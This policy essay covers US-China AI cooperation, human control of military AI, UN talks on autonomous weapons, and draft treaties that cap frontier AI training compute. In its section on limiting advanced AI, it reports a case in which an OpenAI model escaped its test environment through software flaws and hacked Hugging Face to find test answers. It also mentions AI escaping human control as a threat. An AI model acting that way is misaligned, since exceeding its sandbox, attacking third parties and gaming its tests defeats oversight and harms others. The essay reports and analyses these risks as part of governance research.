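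According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

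The understanding reached in Shenzhen on 19 November goes further than any of this but is also the least documented. Bessent described it in several ways on television the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone's decision to change course, while the last might cover only the order that begins a campaign.

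The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It presents the point as Xi's own view, although elsewhere it lists things on which "the two sides agreed". Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but an American president who accused China of breaking the understanding would have no agreed text to cite.

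It is not clear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 24 November, a caption accompanying a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean that the main talks were between the leaders themselves.

### Talks without bargaining

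In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, a standard they could meet even if both countries kept building AI weapons as fast as before.

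Lonergan wrote before the Shenzhen summit, and her description fits the September agreements well. A rule that no machine may launch a major operation is different in kind, because it concerns how armed forces use their weapons. It would count as arms control if it kept either country from doing something it would otherwise do. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the 2024 nuclear statement did so. They think each government had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and did not make its choice depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

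MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to work the same way, with technical experts from government agencies meeting often to compare how they test AI models. The talks would cover only AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They would exclude chip exports, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of releasing its models openly, because each could turn a technical exchange into a trade dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a former US official's hope for modest constraints on both countries' AI, and they think it premature to negotiate "red lines" for a crisis. The governments have already gone slightly beyond this plan by agreeing in September on an incident channel.

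Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because that serves its own interests, whatever the other did. Through talks, experts could share useful methods, such as tests for whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Officials could also learn whether their counterparts understand a danger. An American negotiator can't take a Chinese official's word that China is testing for a risk, but can often tell from a few hours of detailed questions whether anyone has thought seriously about it.

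Parallel action works when a country gains more from a safety measure than it loses by adopting it. Suppose a test prevents accidents worth 5 to the country that runs it and delays a new model by a month, a setback worth 2. The country gains 3 and needs no agreement. But if it loses another 4 by falling a month behind a rival that skips the test, testing alone leaves it worse off by 1, although both countries would gain 3 if both tested. Talks that showed each side what the other was doing might be enough to persuade both to test. If a month's lead is worth more than 3, however, each would rather skip the test while the other ran it, and sharing information would not solve the problem. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

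Some Chinese experts also want to begin with dangers from outside both governments. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject, and suggests confidence-building measures for cyber incidents. This is probably the easiest place to start, but it has little to do with the case of the destroyer and the uncrewed boat. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, with the US Treasury in a leading role, while the armed forces are to handle crises under a separate memorandum. A collision between autonomous craft could be an AI incident, a military crisis or both, and the governments would need to know beforehand which channel to use.

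### What human control would require

Experts from the two countries have been discussing military AI with each other for longer than their governments have. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view of the steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* presents the dialogue's work on preventing and limiting military crises that AI sets off.

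These experts first had to explain their vocabulary to one another, so the two teams wrote parallel lists of terms, published in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). They had no common list by the following autumn. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American terms. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a Chinese defence spokesman said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. American and Chinese officials could both endorse that statement and still disagree about most of the weapons it covers.

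Bessent's November wording has the same defect. If people must be involved in every military decision, both navies are already in breach, because their ships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically when a crew would react too slowly. If the rule covers only "major" operations, it allows those guns, but it also allows an autonomous clash between patrol boats that could grow into a war. Negotiators could replace "major" with a list, for example by requiring a human order for any attack on the other country's territory, crewed ships or satellites.

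"Involved" is even harder to define. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a bunker. A person would have been involved, but with very little reason to refuse. When Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in September 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would use far more missiles and he did not trust the new warning system.

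Petrov was useful because he had reason to doubt the machine and a few minutes to think. An officer who approves targets in seconds may have neither, especially after seeing the system give good advice many times. A stricter rule would therefore have to cover how much time people have to decide and whether they can see evidence that did not come through the AI. None of the public statements from 2024 to 2026 includes such a rule.

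Neither government can see whether a person or a machine made a decision inside the other's command bunker. This matters less for nuclear weapons than for most other uses of AI, because a leader who lets a machine decide gives up personal control over the country's survival. The temptation to do so is stronger in a fast battle with conventional weapons, where waiting for human approval could mean losing a ship.

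A proposal in Breaking Defense (2025) would extend the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France had already made similar statements. But the nuclear powers are less willing to accept a rule written by other countries. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote left the 2024 pledge in place, but it suggests that the United States would rather state its own policy than accept one from the General Assembly.

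UN talks on autonomous weapons have also made slow progress. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the present climate. But he thought countries broadly agreed that people must keep control over the use of force.

### Whether anyone would answer

China has repeatedly left American calls unanswered or cancelled talks when tensions rose. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea, because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down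 a Chinese balloon. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

Part of the reason is that the two countries want different things from such channels. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones operate near America's. Chinese officials have long worried that rules for safe encounters would make those patrols safer and so encourage them. From that point of view, some risk of an accident is useful because it may keep the Americans away. Cutting off talks is also an easy way to express anger. The Soviet Union had less reason to think like this in 1972, because its own navy was by then sailing all over the world and also stood to gain from the rules.

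Routine contact could make silence less likely. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, who saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The governments could also test the incident channel at fixed times, as operators tested the hotline, so that they would notice a failure to reply outside a crisis.

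The incident channel also has a weakness that the 1972 agreement did not, because both crews witness a collision at sea, but only one company or government may know that a model has escaped from a laboratory. A warning would alert the rival to the danger but also reveal a failure and perhaps the model's capabilities. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. That would make voluntary reporting mandatory, but the other government could not detect a breach until the damage reached it.

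If the channel fails in a crisis, the two countries are roughly where they would have been without it, provided that neither has come to depend on it. This low risk is a good reason to try small steps, but a weaker reason to expect them to lead to limits on weapons. The hotline agreement came seven weeks before the test ban, and the navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. In both cases the superpowers were already negotiating the larger treaty, so the same improvement in relations may have produced the small steps too. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating such a treaty.

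## The case for rules on autonomous weapons and other uses

Hotlines and incident channels leave every weapon in place, whereas rules on particular uses would forbid some weapons and restrict others. Supporters of these rules agree with critics such as Dodge and Hochberg that no treaty could limit AI as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement on AI could be as narrow as one of the first modern weapons agreements. In 1868 a group of mostly European governments renounced exploding projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. A bullet that explodes inside a soldier's body gives an army little advantage over an ordinary bullet. The governments did not try to ban explosives, and they kept their artillery shells, which were heavier.

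### What makes a weapon possible to ban

Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they consider it. They may object to a weapon because it causes needless suffering, harms civilians and soldiers indiscriminately, makes war more likely or threatens the political order. Bullets that leave glass in the body are easy to give up because the glass doesn't show up on X-rays and gives armies no special advantage. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet almost all governments have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the greater military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially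 valuable.

Whether a rule is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether governments can check on one another, and how many countries have to take part. Complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Formal checking is rarer than the Cold War treaties might suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

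The framework does not specify how much each condition counts, so it can explain many outcomes after the fact. Military value is especially hard to judge independently, since a weapon that armies never used may look useless only because a ban worked. The evidence that reciprocity matters is firmer. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

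### Blinding lasers and bombed cities

In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could destroy soldiers' eyesight from a distance. In October 1995 governments banned them by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that covers particular weapons in separate protocols. The new protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't limit a laser's power, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can also damage eyes. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined the protocol, and Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success.

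Blinding lasers were easy to give up because many people found deliberate blinding repugnant, armies had other ways to put a soldier out of action, and no army depended on the weapon yet. Verification was weak because inspectors can't measure a designer's intent, but few governments had much reason to cheat.

Restraint on bombing cities failed. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns, but its drafters did not foresee how little protection air defences would give. When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany each promised to spare civilians as long as the other did. For almost a year they mostly avoided bombing each other's cities, although German aircraft bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam. In August 1940 German crews flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

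Even a well-meaning air force would have struggled to obey the rule. A 1941 British study found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Commanders also hoped bombing might win the war. Like the old rules for submarines, the restraint on bombing allowed some attacks and forbade others, so a single error could look like a deliberate change of policy.

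Military value and the ability to comply seem to have mattered more than verification, which does not explain why some limits held and others failed. Governments could hardly check compliance with the ban on blinding lasers, yet it held. Limits on bombing cities failed in the Second World War even though everyone in London and Berlin could see the violations.

### How autonomous weapons compare

| | Blinding lasers | City bombing | Autonomous weapons |
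|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low | High | High and rising |
| **Perceived horribleness** | High | High | High for many people, but disputed |
| **Clarity** | A ban on one purpose | Depended on the target | An agreed description, but disputed limits |
| **Ability to comply** | Easy | Poor, because bombers were inaccurate | Depends on how reliable the software is |
| **Verification** | Weak | Easy | Weak |
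| **Countries needed** | Few | Few | Many |

Autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers. An enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that recognizes the target itself can still finish the attack. One operator could also launch many of these drones at once. Ukraine's heavy use of the Hornet suggests how valuable such weapons have become.

Opponents of these weapons object above all to letting a machine decide whether a person dies. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for binding rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In a survey published that October, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns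 for such a treaty, published the survey with the polling company Dynata, and respondents can approve of a treaty in general without giving anything up.

The moral objection to autonomous weapons may also restrain armies less than the objection to blinding lasers did. A blinding laser causes an injury that most other weapons don't. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, so the objection is to how the decision to attack was made. Some governments also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by being more accurate.

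A complete ban on autonomous weapons looks unlikely to succeed on Lamberth and Scharre's criteria. Many countries would have to take part, because a workshop can build an armed drone from commercial parts, and foreign observers would find it hard to tell whether a drone chose its own target.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty therefore propose two tiers of rules, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In an influential version from 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning two kinds. One is any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't predict well enough to use it lawfully. The other is any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people.

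All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles. They could operate only for a limited time in a limited area with no civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. A ship's automatic gun could meet these conditions at sea, but a drone that searched a town for armed men would not.

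Limits on the area and time in which an autonomous weapon can search give it fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one and attacks the first vehicle it judges to be military. If it watches a single road for ten minutes and sees five civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 0.5 percent. If the same munition searches a district for six hours and sees 2,000, with no military vehicle among them, the chance is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. A commander can keep to such limits without understanding how the software works, which makes the rule easier to obey than a general demand for reliability.

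The ban on attacking people is the most contested part of the proposal. The laws of war let soldiers kill enemy soldiers, but not those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A machine may fail to distinguish them, whereas a tank is a military object whatever its crew intends. But an anti-tank weapon also kills the crew, and infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine. A government that expects a mass infantry attack would be giving up something valuable, and under the principle of mutual security it would want to be confident that its enemy had done the same.

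Even a lawful, supervised weapon can leave it unclear when anyone decided to attack. Commanders have to judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage. A pilot can make that judgment after seeing the target, but someone who launches a munition that will search for targets for six hours has to make it before knowing what the munition will find. Existing law doesn't specify how long such a search may last. A treaty that set limits would leave less of that question to each army's own lawyers.

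### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention's 128 parties customarily decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). "Instrument" could mean a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines, so countries that disagreed about which to adopt could still work on the same text.

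The group met for ten days a year and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Delegates discussed the report the following week, and the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their statements. The parties had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They had also agreed that users need control and human judgment to comply with the law, although Italy's delegate noted that users could exercise these "directly or indirectly".

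To reach consensus, delegates accepted a weaker text. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier draft but not in the final one, and that the language on prohibitions had become less clear. Delegates also disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France believed the report confirmed them, while Cuba regretted that it did not reflect them. Cuba's complaint is serious despite the consensus, because prohibitions are the part most likely to affect what armies buy.

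On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee asked the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The United States had supported the first such resolution in 2023. India had opposed it but did not vote against this one. Countries can vote for "an instrument" more easily than for a binding treaty, so support for new law is weaker than the 163 votes suggest.

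Fewer countries explicitly support a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the Review Conference, where the CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and decided what to do next. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 98 include countries that were only open to negotiating an agreement. Quaranto's count is higher, at more than 120, perhaps because not every country belongs to the CCW.

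Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who led the discussions on new weapons, had proposed a mandate to complete a "draft protocol" by 2028. Protocols bind the countries that join them. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one by 2027. The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and agreed only that the experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments would decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

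The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. During the conference, it had warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The experts have made some progress, moving from listing elements to drafting a text. But drafting has put off the main disagreement for two more years, during which more armies will come to rely on these weapons.

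### Why the leading military powers resist

Russia opposes new rules most directly. Its delegate said in September, through an interpreter, that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia believes autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how, so a country could accept that principle without changing its weapons.

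The United States also starts from existing law, but it was more positive about the talks. Its delegate praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgment. It thought the experts still had to work out how existing rules apply and when armies should review a weapon again after modifying it. It suggested specialist subgroups, more meetings and voluntary exchanges on how countries follow the law. In November it favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions, Jurist reported. Some of the legal questions it raised do need an answer, but a government that wants to avoid a treaty can also use such questions to prolong the talks.

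China said very little in September, but it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". A 2022 Chinese proposal would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: lethality, complete autonomy, no way to stop them, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be illegal, adding an off switch would make it legal. China could then support such a ban without giving up any militarily useful weapon.

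India stressed that countries live in "different security realities". It did not want to stigmatize new technologies or impede legitimate research, and it asked for enough time to continue deliberations. It also opposed separate talks elsewhere that might produce competing rules. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, so a ban that either of them evaded could endanger India. The seven countries that led the campaign for a protocol would risk less, since none of them is a leading military power.

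The four governments that oppose the treaty hold differing positions, but all accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and all joined the consensus on the September text. They disagree with the treaty's supporters about whether an outside rule should limit what their own commanders may decide. A treaty would begin to restrain them only by setting such a limit.

### Voluntary declarations

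Countries that can't agree on a treaty have tried voluntary principles. The best known are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee important applications, and make it possible to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The United States removed that passage before other countries endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

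The declaration covers more than weapons, including software that helps commanders make decisions. Governments could accept such a broad scope because the promises are general and nobody checks whether they are kept. The declaration is probably most useful to countries that are only beginning to buy military AI and have no rules of their own. It does little to reassure a rival, who would need to know what the tests had found.

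The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. None of these texts was binding, so legal force can't be the two countries' only objection.

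Voluntary rules can still help governments reach binding ones. Lamberth and Scharre observe that agreements often build on earlier ones, as the ban on cluster munitions built on the ban on land mines. Regular discussions could also help armies agree on what adequate testing involves. But a government can withdraw its support for a declaration as soon as its policy changes, as the American record since 2023 suggests.

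### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

The CCW works by consensus, which makes progress slow. Its most recent protocol, on unexploded bombs and shells left behind after wars, dates from 2003. Even routine business can stall. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

Some supporters of a treaty would rather negotiate without the countries that block it. Norway and other governments did this with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2007 these governments began a separate process, named after Oslo. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: participants committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign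 groups. They finished the treaty in 2008, and more than 100 countries have joined it.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the current war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. Yet the ban affected some countries and companies outside it, and the stigma seems to have made the weapons harder to sell in peacetime. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs, citing falling orders and the political climate.

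Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than cluster munitions. Unexploded bombs show that a banned weapon was used, while the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or its software chose the target. A treaty that only some countries joined could still restrict exports, prevent its members from buying certain weapons and discourage companies from making them. It would also settle what its members think the law requires. But the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would be the least likely to join, because a member with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty would give up weapons that the neighbour kept.

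Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but argued that it would hardly be effective without the countries that develop and operate these weapons. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Both positions rest on the assumption that the leading powers would accept real limits if the others were patient. The experience with cluster munitions gives some reason to doubt this. After the Oslo treaty was complete, the CCW's parties spent three more years on a weaker protocol that the United States supported. The CCW worked by consensus, so either camp could block the protocol, and it failed in 2011 because many countries that had accepted the full ban thought it would legitimize the weapons.

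Supporters could also take the question to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. Countries that had voted against it or abstained were still free not to join. The October resolution received 163 votes, so supporters probably have enough to do the same. They would gain a text that the objectors had not weakened, but would probably lose those objectors' cooperation.

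The new CCW mandate makes it harder for governments to start a rival process before 2028, because they would look as if they had abandoned talks they had just agreed to. They could instead set the end of 2028 as a deadline and, if the experts had produced only voluntary guidelines by then, take their preferred draft elsewhere, with two more years of technical work behind it.

### The Minab school strike

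A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026. According to Wan and colleagues, the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that people normally fire at a target they have already chosen. They cite an Iranian figure of 168 dead, while O'Connor reports 156.

The cause is also uncertain. Wan and colleagues, relying on a Military Times investigation, think the Maven targeting system probably processed old data that still classified the site as a military compound. The building had been a school for more than ten years. Wan and colleagues add that officers in effect deferred to the algorithm. O'Connor cites media reports of ignored warnings, which would point to a human failure instead. Public accounts don't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed a record that someone had entered years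 earlier.

Outdated records caused similar disasters long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners misidentified the building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. AI may make such errors more common by increasing the number of targets. If one record in 100 is out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day, as in the Iran campaign, will hit about ten wrong places unless someone checks the records first.

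Analysts could check targets carefully even at that speed. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could cover in an eight-hour shift. A real review would need more people, because several specialists might have to look at the same target and some information would take days to confirm. But an army that can afford thousands of missiles can afford more analysts. The time each target gets depends partly on how many analysts an army assigns and how fast it chooses to strike, and a rule could address those choices.

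The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. That supports the American and Russian view that existing law covers AI, but it leaves each army to decide what is feasible when software produces targets faster than people can examine them. The Shenzhen understanding that people should be involved in military decisions would not help if officers approved the strike. A useful rule would have to be more specific. For example, it could require a recent image of every fixed target, or a second source that did not come through the same database.

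Such a rule would regulate AI-supported targeting without having to define an autonomous weapon. Rivals would have trouble checking whether an army followed it, because target files are secret. But they could see whether a government kept a promise to publish an investigation within a set time after its forces hit a school or hospital.

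## The case for limiting the most advanced AI itself

A ban on autonomous weapons would not slow the development of more capable general-purpose models, which some people think pose the greatest danger. They fear a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in California, have drafted a full treaty to prevent it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want, and that if it escaped human control, it could kill everyone, whichever country had built it. They also worry that a state about to fall too far behind to catch up might attack while it still could.

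Much of the evidence for the first danger is expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and a government that thinks they are far too high has much less reason to sign. Some evidence also comes from how models behave. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a case in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

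Supporters want an international limit because one country could not gain much time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How a limit on training compute works

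Ideally a treaty would limit what models can do, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Most proposals therefore use training compute as a rough substitute. It depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two calculations per parameter to run the model and another four to work out how to adjust it. That gives a rule of thumb:

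training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer has 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they deliver 4 × 10^18, and training takes 1.5 million seconds, or roughly 17 days. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can reach almost 10^15 FLOP per second, but in practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes about 40 percent of that speed.

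Training with half as many chips would take 35 days but use the same amount of compute. So a developer can't get around the limit by training slowly, and an inspector who knows how many chips a site has can calculate how long a forbidden run would take. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and determine what they were being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest, for example, slowing the connections between groups of chips so that they can run a model but not train a large one. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations.

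### A treaty with a fixed ceiling

The draft by Scher and colleagues has three thresholds. The times in this table assume chips as fast as those in the example.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models older than the agreement | 7 hours | 6 months |
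| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training any model | 3 days | 5 years |

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of larger clusters would have to put them in declared facilities within 120 days. Assuming faster, less precise arithmetic, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest.

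Leading developers had already passed the ceiling. Between 50 and 100 existing models were above it by mid-2025, and the model in the worked example would exceed it six times over. People could keep using the existing models, and the technical body that administers the treaty could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A ceiling on compute would not stop models from improving through better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research on training methods and more efficient chips. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited research. This is probably the hardest part for a democracy to accept. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here.

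An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could act only by consensus, even on surprise inspections, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The McCloy–Zorin principles of 1961 ruled out this kind of veto. The council could punish a violation by ordering extra monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions, but either government could presumably block a finding against itself.

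The treaty would therefore have to rely on its last resort, "protective actions", against those two countries. A government with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take such actions without the council's approval, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a great power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed its territory. Protective actions could also target countries that had left the treaty or never joined it.

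Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's disadvantages. They may overstate this loss, because American companies could keep running their existing models while China could not train new ones to match them. For some years the treaty might work more like a freeze on current positions than an equal ceiling, and China might resist it as the Soviet Union resisted limits on multiple warheads. In return, China could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval instead of facing American export controls. A government that fears superintelligence could consider this a fair exchange and feel safer, but one that expects to win the race and control the result would not.

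The draft offers other countries less than it offers the United States and China, which could amend it without a vote by the other parties. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario of what governments should do instead. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, the project gives this plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

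According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the two countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training while they negotiated. Training would then resume under a limit on what models can do, instead of a fixed limit on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that both countries would raise this limit together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level would then work on making superintelligence safe. Each country would regulate its own companies, but the companies would have to publish their training methods and open their research data centres to outside scrutiny.

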